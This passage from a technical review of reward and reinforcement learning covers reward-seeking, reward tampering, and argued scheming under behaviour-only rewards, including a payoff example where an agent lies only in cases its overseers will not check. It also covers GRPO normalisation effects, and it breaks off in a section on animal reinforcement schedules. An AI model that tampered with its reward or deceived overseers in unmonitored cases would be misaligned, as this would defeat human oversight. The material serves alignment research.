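One reason to expect agents to optimize reward is that theorems guarantee convergence to an optimal policy. Turner replies with the example of a hugely rewarding drug on the far side of the world. Value iteration would pass the drug's value back from state to state, and the resulting policy would be to cross the world to get it. People who have never tried the drug don't do this, because no experience has updated them towards it. The guarantees also require an agent to keep trying every action, which an agent in the real world couldn't do because trying each one even once would soon destroy it. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to such agents "even in spirit".

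That goes too far for ordinary behaviour. A language model in training may produce each of two common phrasings thousands of times, so the optimal policy is a decent guide to which one it will end up using. The reply is much stronger for the rare and drastic actions Turner had in mind, such as seizing control of the reward mechanism.

The other standard reason is selection: training keeps whatever earns reward, so it should yield agents that aim at reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the success of an organism's genes in later generations, and did not produce people who mainly pursue that. So "we selected for X" doesn't establish "we got something that pursues X". Besides, selecting on reward selects just as hard on everything that always accompanies it. If the agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only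 red object around, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally. (CoinRun's coin and the end of its level had the same relation.)

This leaves reward-seeking on the list of possible motives but takes away its head start. It also depends on the word "always".

### Imperfect rewards

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected that in practice reward and task completion don't coincide. Suppose the person with the button can't see behind the sofa, and presses it when the robot shoves trash there. A policy of doing whatever gets the button pressed now earns more reward than a policy of binning trash. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts the network, should tend to favour the button policy once the robot understands its surroundings well enough. The robot doesn't need to explore exotic actions for this to happen, because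 the two policies already behave differently in everyday training. Christiano also gave little weight to Turner's comparison with humans. He saw people's failure to chase reward as weak evidence about what reinforcement learning produces, because much else goes on in a brain. Turner himself grants in a footnote that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure, which counts against his comparison.

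Turner replied that a policy's higher score is a reason why training *should* arrive at it, but doesn't explain how training would get there. An agent's actions affect its own training data. He imagined an agent that has learned from earlier rewards to seek raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth a hundred times the reward. If the agent cares about raspberries and foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries instead, it stays out of the maze and the update never happens. The obvious objection is that an agent able to predict its own updates can also predict the reward, and that existing planning programs would head for the blueberry.

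Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about ordinary errors. The raspberry agent needs a good deal of foresight, but the robot can push trash behind the sofa by accident, earn a press, and then do it more often. Even so, the robot may only be learning to want trash out of the person's sight, which is not a desire for reward. The objection makes it more likely that errors in a reward will shape motives, but it doesn't show that reward itself becomes the motive.

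Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, accepted that a reward shapes an agent's motives without defining them, but he disagreed with Turner's advice to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximise and ask instead how to grow good cognition inside the agent. Ngo answered that designers have few tools for growing good cognition, and that improving the reward, including by making it depend on the network's activations, is a very good one. When Turner objected that he had little idea which rewards produce which cognition, Ngo said that we can expect rewarding lies to produce a less honest agent without knowing the full mapping. Turner agreed with that point. They therefore disagree little in practice about rewards for plainly bad behaviour. The disagreement stays open for properties such as delay, density and order, because common sense doesn't suggest which setting is better.

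### Agents that learn to look for reward

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that the claim fails even when restricted to model-free methods, because a simple training method can produce a sophisticated learner. In his example, there are two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A network with no inputs or memory learns to pull left. If the experimenter stops training and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left forever. A second network, which has a memory of its past rewards, is trained by the same method in a game where the levers swap from time to time. With its weights frozen, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times after a swap, then switches to the other. The training method involves no planning or model of the game, but it produces a network that adjusts its behaviour to keep getting the reward.

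This is compatible with Turner's essay, in which he allowed that some training set-ups might produce reward optimizers. He also granted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that explicitly plans for maximum reward, would seize control of its reward, but he denied that training real networks leads towards AIXI. The lever game also can't show whether the second network is a reward optimizer in his sense, because the game's only task is to collect the reward.

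The example fits both views of reward properties. Whether the network learned to track the rewards depended on whether they had stayed steady or swapped, as the learning-trajectory view implies. But someone who holds the optimal-policy view will reply that tracking the reward is the optimal policy in a game where the levers swap.

Gwern also argued that language models learn to imitate a huge amount of text by people, who plan and pursue rewards. A model trained on such text may therefore be able to treat reward as a target before reinforcement learning begins.

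### What Turner kept and what he gave up

In 2025 Turner, again writing as TurnTrout, conceded much of that last point. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to form early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that the agent wouldn't have a concept of reward that early. People come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model has been trained on text about reward before its first reinforcement update. In the toy version above, $x_{\text{press}}$ isn't zero at the start, so the first reward can strengthen it.

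He gave two more reasons for thinking that reward optimizers are more likely than he had thought in 2022. Models may learn from their training data the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and then behave that way. A reward optimizer also seems easy to make deliberately. He suggested instructing a model to maximise numerical reward, then training on its answers with the instruction removed, which is a form of recontextualization.

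He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and says that people who cite "reward hacking" against him are confusing gaming the specification with optimizing reward. A model that hard-codes the answers to a programming test is gaming the specification, whereas a reward optimizer would pursue the reward number itself and might overwrite the code that computes it. As evidence for his prediction, he cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually towards editing its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

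The low count is good evidence about tampering in that set-up, but weak evidence about motives, because a model could want reward and still have learned not to tamper. Turner himself says that nobody has experimental data on a less obvious form of reward-seeking, where a model leaves the reward code alone and chooses whatever scores highest. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question of motive either. A line such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" might express a real goal, but it might also be a loose way of talking about doing well, or an imitation of how AIs talk in the training text.

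He will therefore count his prediction as wrong if someone publishes a system, trained by standard reinforcement learning and not told to maximise reward, that meets two conditions. First, across varied tasks, when it can either do the task or get more reward, it must choose the reward more than 70% of the time. Second, it must try to influence the reward signal, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it. A follow-up question is whether reinforcement learning alone was responsible, which a researcher could check by repeating the result on a model that had never read about AI. The second condition makes this standard stricter than the 2022 definition, which would cover a model that reliably abandoned its task for a higher score but never interfered with the scoring.

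Turner says the schedule claim would stand even if someone met these conditions. That seems right, because a reward optimizer would itself be a product of its reinforcement history.

### A value function that training keeps correcting

Steven Byrnes agrees with Turner that agents don't automatically want reward, but he thinks the reward function keeps shaping what they want for as long as they keep learning. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) explains how this would work in a hypothetical brain-like AI that uses a model of the world to imagine plans and a learned *value function* to rate how good each plan seems. The actual reward corrects the value function afterwards, but the reward function plays no part in choosing a plan. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes your model of the world but not your desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying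 it gives you a new desire.

An agent's value function can lead it to avoid a reward it knows about. Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design* that many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their brain's reward function would rate the drug highly. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and in effect edit their own reward function to agree with their values. These people resemble Turner's raspberry agent, but Byrnes regards such cases as exceptions that persist only if something keeps counteracting the updates.

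Byrnes calls the result of too much updating *over-sculpting*. If the reward includes approval from people, a capable agent may discover that it can get approval by kidnapping their families. Too little updating, or *under-sculpting*, leaves the agent with whatever desires it had when the updates stopped. Byrnes matches under-sculpting to goal misgeneralization, which occurs when nobody updates the desires, and over-sculpting to specification gaming, which occurs when continued updates make them worse.

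Byrnes doubts that stopping training partway would work, because it relies on the agent learning the intended desire before the loopholes. He expects an agent to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because the first is directly connected to something the agent can observe, the other person's annoyance. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong lesson. He finds it more promising to block some updates and allow others. A designer might install one strong desire by hand and prevent any other from becoming stronger. An agent might also block updates itself, as Byrnes does by never trying cigarettes. This is welcome if the agent's desires are good, but dangerous if they aren't, because the agent can avoid correction in the same way.

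Freezing an agent's desires also creates a problem, because they attach to concepts such as "human flourishing", which shift as the agent learns more and meets technologies nobody had imagined. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes a dilemma. If the updates continue, new circumstances eventually make the reward measure something other than what the designer meant, but if they stop, the old lessons gradually lose their original meaning. He finds both options unacceptable at first sight and leans mostly towards continuing the updates, as happens in people.

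On this account, the importance of many reward properties depends on whether the updates continue. With enough further experience, the effects of an early bonus or an unlucky order of lessons should fade from the value function, leaving only the effects of consistent errors in the reward. If the designer or the agent stops the updates, the order of the rewards and which of them came often enough to leave a strong desire can affect the agent permanently.

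### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

Byrnes cares most about whether a reward depends only on outward behaviour. Such rewards include game scores and reward models trained on examples of good and bad answers. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that they will eventually produce AIs that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave.

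Suppose an agent gains 1 from each lie and loses 10 each time it is caught, and its overseers check one case in five. If the agent always lies, it averages $1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1$ per case. If it never lies, it gets 0. If it can tell which cases the overseers will check and lies only in the others, it averages 0.8. Checking 99 cases in 100 reduces that average to 0.01, which is still more than the agent gets from honesty. So better monitoring reduces the gain from selective lying, but it doesn't make honesty the optimal policy as long as the agent can tell which cases the overseers won't check.

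Designers could add *honeypots*, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes recommends them as a check but doubts that they change what the agent wants. A prisoner who has been caught and punished several times still wants to escape. If a riot leaves the gate open and a bus waiting, he gets on the bus, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail. Another hope is that a network will learn the simpler rule "never lie" rather than the rule with an exception. Byrnes replies that game-playing programs easily learn exceptions, such as avoiding Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue. That is a fair reply when the exception earns a lot of reward, but only experiments can show whether a network learns an exception that earns 0.01 on average. Byrnes also thought in 2025 that the argument applied less to the language models of the time, whose abilities came mostly from imitating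 text, and that it would apply more as reinforcement learning contributed more.

Byrnes's alternative takes human compassion as a model. If an all-powerful being offered to buy your spouse a bubble tea for pressing a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens, you would refuse, even if nobody would ever know. Byrnes thinks this is because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. In his terms, the brain's reward function responds to what you believe as well as what you do, so it works even when no one is watching. But he thinks some internal rewards, such as curiosity bonuses, make alignment harder.

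He has changed his mind about why compassion lasts. In *Perils* he stressed selective updating, in which the brain learns compassion when other people are present and doesn't unlearn it when they are absent. In his 2026 *Notes* he says he had overstated this connection, since under-sculpting by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion. The reward protects the aliens because it targets the right thing, the belief that they are happy. This brings him nearer to the optimal-policy view, because he now gives more weight to what the reward is for than to when the updates stop. But the standard theorems about equivalent rewards don't cover a reward for beliefs.

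### How much the route matters

Some researchers complained that Turner's essay contained nothing new. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper, had already separated the objective used in training from the objective a trained system acquires, and one kind of mismatch between them was already known as goal misgeneralization. Turner answered that the paper still called the reward an objective and focused mostly on what training selects for. He also said he kept meeting researchers who accepted the distinction but still predicted an agent's behaviour from the reward. Part of this dispute is about words, since people who agree about every update a network receives can still disagree about whether to call the reward its objective.

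The degree of path dependence affects what a designer needs to know to predict how an agent will turn out. If it is low, any route through training ends at much the same agent, and the designer can predict the result from the objective, the data and the kind of network. Reward still works by reinforcement, but knowing this is of little use to the designer. If path dependence is high, the designer also has to know what the agent learned first. Byrnes says that for an agent whose desires fully match its reward, you can at least look at the reward function and discuss which strategies would score highly. For an agent that locks in its desires partway, the outcome may depend on its training environment and perhaps even on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. He counts this as a minor danger, partly because it still seems possible to make some guesses.

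By argument alone, we can establish that one training record is compatible with several motives, and that no convergence theorem forces a realistic agent to adopt a particular one. We can't establish how large the effects are, or often even their direction. For example, Turner's mechanism is compatible with a language model becoming either more or less honest when it is rewarded for each correct step as well as for the final answer. Turner also acknowledges that describing a network's updates in English sentences, as he does with the robot, may not match what gradients do.

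A researcher could train a dozen copies of a network on each of two rewards with the same optimal policies, then test them in situations that training never covered. If copies trained on the same reward differ widely, chance events during training matter. If the copies within each group agree but the two groups differ, the form of the reward matters, even though the outcome is predictable. The learning-trajectory view requires only the second result. A related method is to keep the rewarded answers the same and change only the prompt. Researchers who did this trained a language model only on correct answers and still made it more likely to game its tests.

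## Mathematical analyses of how reward steers learning

In small enough problems, you can calculate how much the form of a reward matters. The smallest is the *two-armed bandit*, in which there is only one situation and the agent pulls one of two arms, each of which gives a reward. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it does change what the agent learns from a pull and, with some algorithms, which arm it ends up pulling forever.

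### One pull of the worse arm

Suppose the better arm pays 1 and the worse arm pays 0.5. A *softmax* policy has one adjustable number per arm, $\theta_1$ for the better arm and $\theta_2$ for the worse, and pulls arm $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2}}$$

Its expected reward is $J = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$. A policy-gradient method moves the two numbers in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. Because $\nabla\pi(a) = \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$, that direction is

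$$\nabla J = \sum_a r(a)\,\nabla\pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over arms sampled from the policy, so the agent can estimate it from a single pull, as $r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$, without knowing the other arm's reward. Multiplying this estimate by the learning rate $\alpha$ gives the update that trained the corridor robot. With two arms, this update raises the pulled arm's number by $\alpha\, r(a)\,(1-\pi(a))$ and lowers the other arm's number by the same amount.

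Suppose the agent starts with no preference, has a learning rate of 1, and happens to pull the worse arm. The reward of 0.5 raises $\theta_2$ by 0.25 and lowers $\theta_1$ by 0.25, so the probability of the worse arm rises from 50% to about 62%. The update reinforces the mistake because any positive reward makes the action that came before it more likely.

Subtracting 0.75 from both rewards changes them to 0.25 and −0.25. The same pull then lowers the probability of choosing the worse arm to about 44%.

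| | Rewards 1 and 0.5 | Rewards 0.25 and −0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the worse arm after one pull of it | 62% | 44% |
| Probability of the worse arm after one pull of the better arm | 27% | 44% |
| Average change in $\theta_1-\theta_2$ from the first pull | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that the first three pulls are all of the worse arm | 22% | 8% |

The third row is the same in both columns because subtracting any baseline $b$ from every reward changes the update from each pull but not the average update. The average changes by $b\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$, which equals $b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)$. This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

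### Baselines that change where training ends

Engineers usually subtract a baseline to reduce noise. In the table, once the rewards are 0.25 and −0.25, either pull has the same effect, so the first step no longer depends on luck. Standard optimisation theory predicts that less noise means faster learning, and that two baselines that leave the same amount of noise should work about equally well.

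Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that this prediction fails. They used a bandit with three arms, whose rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0. The agent initially had a probability of about 88% of choosing the arm with zero reward and less than 1% of choosing the best arm. They calculated the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates, then tried baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it. These two baselines give updates with equal variance because the variance is a quadratic function of the baseline.

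The agents learned by *natural policy gradient*, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, so a rare action has a large effect when it occurs. With the higher baseline, all fifteen runs ended at the best arm. With the lower one, the agents quickly settled on a single arm, which in some runs was the arm that pays 0.7. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. It happens because most rewards count as positive when the baseline is low, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it has just done. A high baseline makes most rewards count as negative, so the agent moves away from its latest choice and tries the others, which is slower but makes it less likely to get stuck.

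An agent can stay stuck on a worse action permanently. Chung and colleagues trained an agent on a two-armed bandit that pays 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1, which is equivalent to adding 1 to both rewards. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the agent settled on the worse arm 5%, 14% or 22% of the time, more often at higher learning rates. Longer training wouldn't fix every run. With a learning rate of 1 and both arms equally likely at first, an agent that starts by pulling the worse arm will pull it again with probability 88%, then 96%, then 98% if it keeps choosing that arm. These probabilities approach 1 so quickly that the agent has about a 41% chance of choosing the worse arm on every pull from the start, however long it trains.

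Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this in the two-armed case, because both possible updates then make the agent more likely to pull the better arm. But reducing noise isn't a reliable guide to choosing a baseline. Chung and colleagues proved that in their three-armed bandit, the baseline that minimises noise in the updates can still lead to permanent failure, while with a noisier one the agent is certain to reach the best arm. The noise-minimising baseline can fall below 0.7, the second-best arm's reward, and pulling that arm then makes the agent more likely to pull it again.

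*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) studies the *value baseline*, which is the policy's current expected reward. It proves that natural policy gradient with this baseline, and a suitably controlled learning rate, converges to the best policy with probability 1. The baseline helps by making updates less aggressive rather than less noisy, since they can be arbitrarily noisy with or without it. Without the baseline, a run of bad pulls can shrink the best arm's probability exponentially, and the agent may never try that arm again. The baseline keeps any arm's probability from shrinking faster than $1/t$ after $t$ steps. Since the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, the agent keeps trying every arm.

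These results concern the final policy as well as the speed of learning. Even with unlimited training, the same starting policy can end in different places under two rewards that rank all policies identically. This is a clear mathematical case for the learning-trajectory view, but a narrow one, because it depends on the algorithm. For the plain update in the table, Chung and colleagues proved a convergence result in the two-armed case, so an unlucky start there slows learning. If the algorithm subtracts its own average reward as a baseline, adding 1 to every reward also adds 1 to the baseline, and the offset cancels. An engineer who knows about the problem can therefore fix it without changing the reward. In a task that the agent can end, an offset may also change the optimal policy.

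### Group normalisation in language models

Language models are usually trained with a baseline that comes from the model's own answers. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and a checker scores each one. The training algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

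$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \varepsilon}$$

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The policy-gradient update uses the advantage instead of the reward for every word of the answer.

Adding 5 to every reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, because the mean also rises by 5. So does multiplying every reward by 10, because the deviations from the mean and their spread both grow tenfold. The rewards of 1 and 10 that had such different effects on the corridor robot would therefore have the same effect under GRPO. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is right and the rewards are 0 or 1, *SPPO* (2026) gives the advantages as about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. With one right answer in four, they are 1.73 and −0.58.

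Problems arise when something besides correctness affects the reward. Suppose a designer adds a 0.01 bonus for a tidy layout, intending it to have only a small influence, and one answer in the group earns it.

| Rewards of the four answers | Reward minus mean | Advantage under GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1.01, 1, 0, 0 | 0.51, 0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | 1.01, 0.99, −1.00, −1.00 |
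| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.01, 1, 1, 1 | 0.0075, −0.0025, −0.0025, −0.0025 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the bonus has the small effect the designer intended. When all four answers are right, the bonus has as large an effect as being the only right answer does in the first row, and so would a bonus of 0.0001. The designer's choice of 0.01 therefore matters early in training, when most groups are mixed, but hardly matters later, once the model gets most questions right. The bonus has the same large effect when every answer is wrong, which is probably worse because the model then has nothing else to learn from.

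Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, traced a complete training failure to this effect. Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. To give the agents more frequent feedback, Wang also rewarded improvements in how well they predicted what they would observe next. These small rewards cancel out over a run, as in potential-based shaping, leaving a total between −0.1 and 0.1. (Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't strictly apply, because here the potential depends on the agent's own predictions.)

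Agents of the two larger sizes improved at first, then collapsed to near-perfect prediction and almost no success. No intervention that Wang tried could recover them. Of the eleven runs that kept the bonus and the standard normalisation to the end, those in a very simple synthetic environment stalled and the rest collapsed. Making the bonus ten times smaller didn't help. Agents finished with success rates of 1% or less at weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

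The optimal policy can't explain this collapse. Since the bonus can differ by at most 0.2 between two runs, the best policy under the combined reward would lose at most 0.2 on the original reward, where one success is worth 10, yet the agents ended up with almost nothing. Wang worked alone and mostly tested one kind of bonus, but the experiment that removed the division is strong evidence about the cause.

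The stretching can also help. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) had a small model answer each of 30 competition problems eight times and rewarded agreement with the most common answer. They added a bonus of at most 0.05 for reasoning whose word-by-word uncertainty followed a particular pattern. They show that the bonus's weight nearly cancels when all eight answers agree, so a group that would otherwise have produced no update produces a full-sized one. With the bonus, average accuracy on four benchmarks was about 2 percentage points higher. They also warn that all eight answers can be wrong even when they agree.

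### Which effects of normalisation last

If rewards are only 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation mostly changes how much each question counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right gain weight. The effect is modest in small groups. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that with eight answers per group, the weights differ by a factor of at most 1.51. That paper's recommender system learns from what many people would choose, and the distortion can be much larger if the reward is the fraction of people who named an item. A recommendation that one person in 40 named can then receive the same advantage as one that all 40 named. One such run diverged after about 850 steps, though another model trained well on the same kind of reward once the researchers controlled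 the length of its answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also change which policy training favours. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studies models that predict chance events. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so the best prediction is 80%. In a group of two answers scored against the same outcome, one predicts 80% and the other 99%. The 99% prediction scores 0.21 higher if the event happens, and the 80% prediction scores 3.00 higher if it doesn't, so the 80% prediction is ahead by 0.43 on average. After normalisation, though, the better answer always gets +1 and the other −1, whatever the gap between them. The 99% prediction scores higher four times in five, so training favours it. The paper reports that GRPO does push models towards overconfidence in this way, and that leaving out the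 division gives well-calibrated predictions.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) measures a similar shift for a bonus for variety within a group. It calculates that the division moves the probability at which training settles by up to 0.19, and trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the predicted values. In both cases, the division changes the final policy even though the designer's reward function stays the same. The optimal-policy view still holds if we describe the algorithm as creating a new objective, but that objective can't be determined from the reward function alone.

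The simplest fix is to drop the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three common methods. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. Discarding those groups isn't enough when there is a bonus, because the bonus gives an otherwise uniform group some spread. Wang found that skipping the groups in which every attempt failed only partly rescued training. Another option is to divide by the spread across a whole batch of questions. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* tried this with some success, but dividing within each group gave better results on its 2-billion-parameter model.

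Division can also amplify noise, because when the answers to a question are nearly equal in quality, most of the spread in their scores may be error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in the update is then inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a learned model supplied dense, noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

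### How far apart the rewards are

Without the division, the spread of the rewards matters again. In the two-armed bandit, the average first update is proportional to the gap between the arms' rewards. If the worse arm paid 0.99 instead of 0.5, the better arm would still be best, but the agent would learn this fifty times more slowly.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this to language models that learn from a *reward model*, a network trained to score answers as people would. They define *reward variance* as the variance of the scores over the answers the language model is likely to give. If this variance is low, the gradient is close to zero and stays small for a long time. They proved that, however accurately the reward model ranks the answers, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast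 as (reward variance)$^{-1/3}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several reward models, after putting all the rewards on a common scale. A high-quality reward model stood in for the true reward. They made another reward model by squeezing its scores together without changing the order of the answers, so the new one was perfectly accurate but had a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on reward models that had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. For the first couple of passes,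 an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward.

That advantage is about speed. Razin and colleagues note that if training continues long enough on an imperfect reward model, the true reward stops rising sooner and may fall. The experiment is also compatible with the middle position, because two rewards that rank single answers the same way can still rank policies that mix answers differently, as in Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot example.

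In a follow-up, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, showed that a mediocre answer can hold up training. Under the exact gradient, a softmax policy changes the number for answer $y$ at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big)$$

so an answer gains from being common as well as from being good. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 1%, a mediocre answer has reward 0.8 and probability 30%, and everything else has reward −1. The expected reward is −0.44. The number for the best answer then rises at a rate of 0.014 and the number for the mediocre one at 0.372, about 26 times faster. Soon the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the gradient nearly vanishes, and training stalls. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. Giving the mediocre answer a reward of −1 removes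 the delay, even though that reward is wrong and changes the ranking of policies.

Two rewards with the same optimal responses can teach a model different things. Shang and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to write responses that met two requirements, such as starting with a verb. A dense reward gave half a point for each requirement and a sparse reward gave a point only for meeting both, so a response that met both was optimal under either. When one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, the dense reward could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the sparse reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In other cases the dense reward succeeded and the sparse reward failed, so the results don't give a simple rule about which is better.

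In the proved case, where each answer has its own parameter, the mediocre answer only delays learning the best one. But a neural network shares parameters across answers, so raising the probability of one answer affects how it learns others. Shang and colleagues show that if the best and mediocre answers have opposed features, so that learning one works against the other, the policy may never reach the best answer. In practice, training runs stop after a fixed budget, so a long enough delay determines which model the developer gets.

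### Many right answers and one starting model

Language model tasks often have several equally correct solutions. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning tends to favour the solution closest to the starting model. Closeness here means a small *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose a model starts by giving right answer A 30% of the time, right answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers the other 60%. Any mixture of A and B is optimal. The mixture nearest to the starting model keeps the three-to-one ratio, with 75% A and 25% B. Its divergence from the starting model is 0.92, compared with 1.20 for answering only A and 2.30 for answering only B. You can reach this mixture by sampling from the model, discarding the wrong answers and refitting the model to the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues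 treat policy-gradient training on right-or-wrong rewards as a repeated version of this procedure, and they prove that under certain conditions it converges to the nearest optimal policy.

Their experiments compare reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate answers from another source. A model with 3 billion parameters could reach the same score by either method on new tasks in mathematics, science questions and software tool use, but reinforcement learning preserved more of its earlier abilities. In a toy task with handwritten digits, where any even digit was accepted as the label for an even digit, the divergence from the starting model closely predicted how much the model forgot ($R^2 = 0.96$).

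The important factor seems to be *on-policy* training, which means training on the model's own answers. A method that sampled from the model and used only its correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that used both good and bad answers from outside the model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers calculated the nearest correct labelling of the digits and trained the network to imitate it, the network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning.

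The theorem is less robust than the experiments. It assumes that each round fully or almost fully refits the model to its own correct answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not meet its conditions. Ordinary gradient steps don't meet them even in the example above. By the formula for exact gradients, A's number rises three times as fast as B's at the start, so the ratio of A's probability to B's grows. By the time the model is wrong only 1% of the time, A makes up about 96% of its right answers instead of 75%.

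Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that the same thing happens under GRPO. The more common of two right answers appears more often in the group of sampled answers and receives more of the update, so it becomes even more common. Once an answer's probability is well below one divided by the size of the group, the model rarely produces it and can hardly relearn it. In their small test problem, even a model that started with equal probabilities ended up with a single right answer, determined by chance. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) similarly concludes that sampling noise makes a policy drift among equally correct solutions until it settles on a few.

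So the claim that training stays near the starting model holds in comparison with imitation, but not as an exact rule. A policy that answers only A is further from the starting model than the ideal mixture is, but much nearer than one that answers only B. These results all concern the final policy, since the reward doesn't push later training from one equally rewarded answer to another. They don't compare two reward functions, so they only partly support the learning-trajectory view.

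A designer who cares how a model divides its choices among right answers can put that preference into the objective. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for favouring some right answers over others, which makes an even spread the only optimum. On one set of competition problems, this raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts by up to 10%. This approach works when someone can identify the alternatives and say which mixture is best. A checker given only the final number can't distinguish calculating an answer from copying a leaked one, so a model that starts out copying more often than it calculates will probably end up copying almost every time.

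## Experiments on reward schedules in animals and people

The learning-trajectory view takes its vocabulary from research on animal learning, where a *schedule of reinforcement* is the rule that determines which of an animal's actions earn a reward. Turner and Byrnes also argue from how people come to value things, but researchers can't repeat a person's childhood under a different schedule. In experiments with rats, they can change when and how often pressing a lever earns food while keeping the rewarded action the same.

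The psychologist B. F. Skinner first tried rewarding only some lever presses because he was running short of food pellets, which he made himself, according to the foreword to the reissued *Schedules of Reinforcement* (2015). He asked himself why he had to reward every press, and tried rewarding one a minute instead.

Many later studies compare two kinds of schedule. A *ratio* schedule gives a reward after a certain number of presses, while an *interval* schedule rewards the first press after a certain time has passed. In the random versions, the number or the time varies around an average. As *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice* (2012) explains, an animal on a ratio schedule gets more food by pressing more, but on an interval schedule extra presses add very little. Suppose a rat presses at random moments, ten times a minute on average. It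 gets one reward a minute on a ratio schedule that averages ten presses per reward, and 0.91 on an interval schedule that averages 60 seconds. If the rat doubles its pace, it gets two rewards a minute on the ratio schedule and 0.95 on the interval schedule.

### Pressing for food the animal no longer wants

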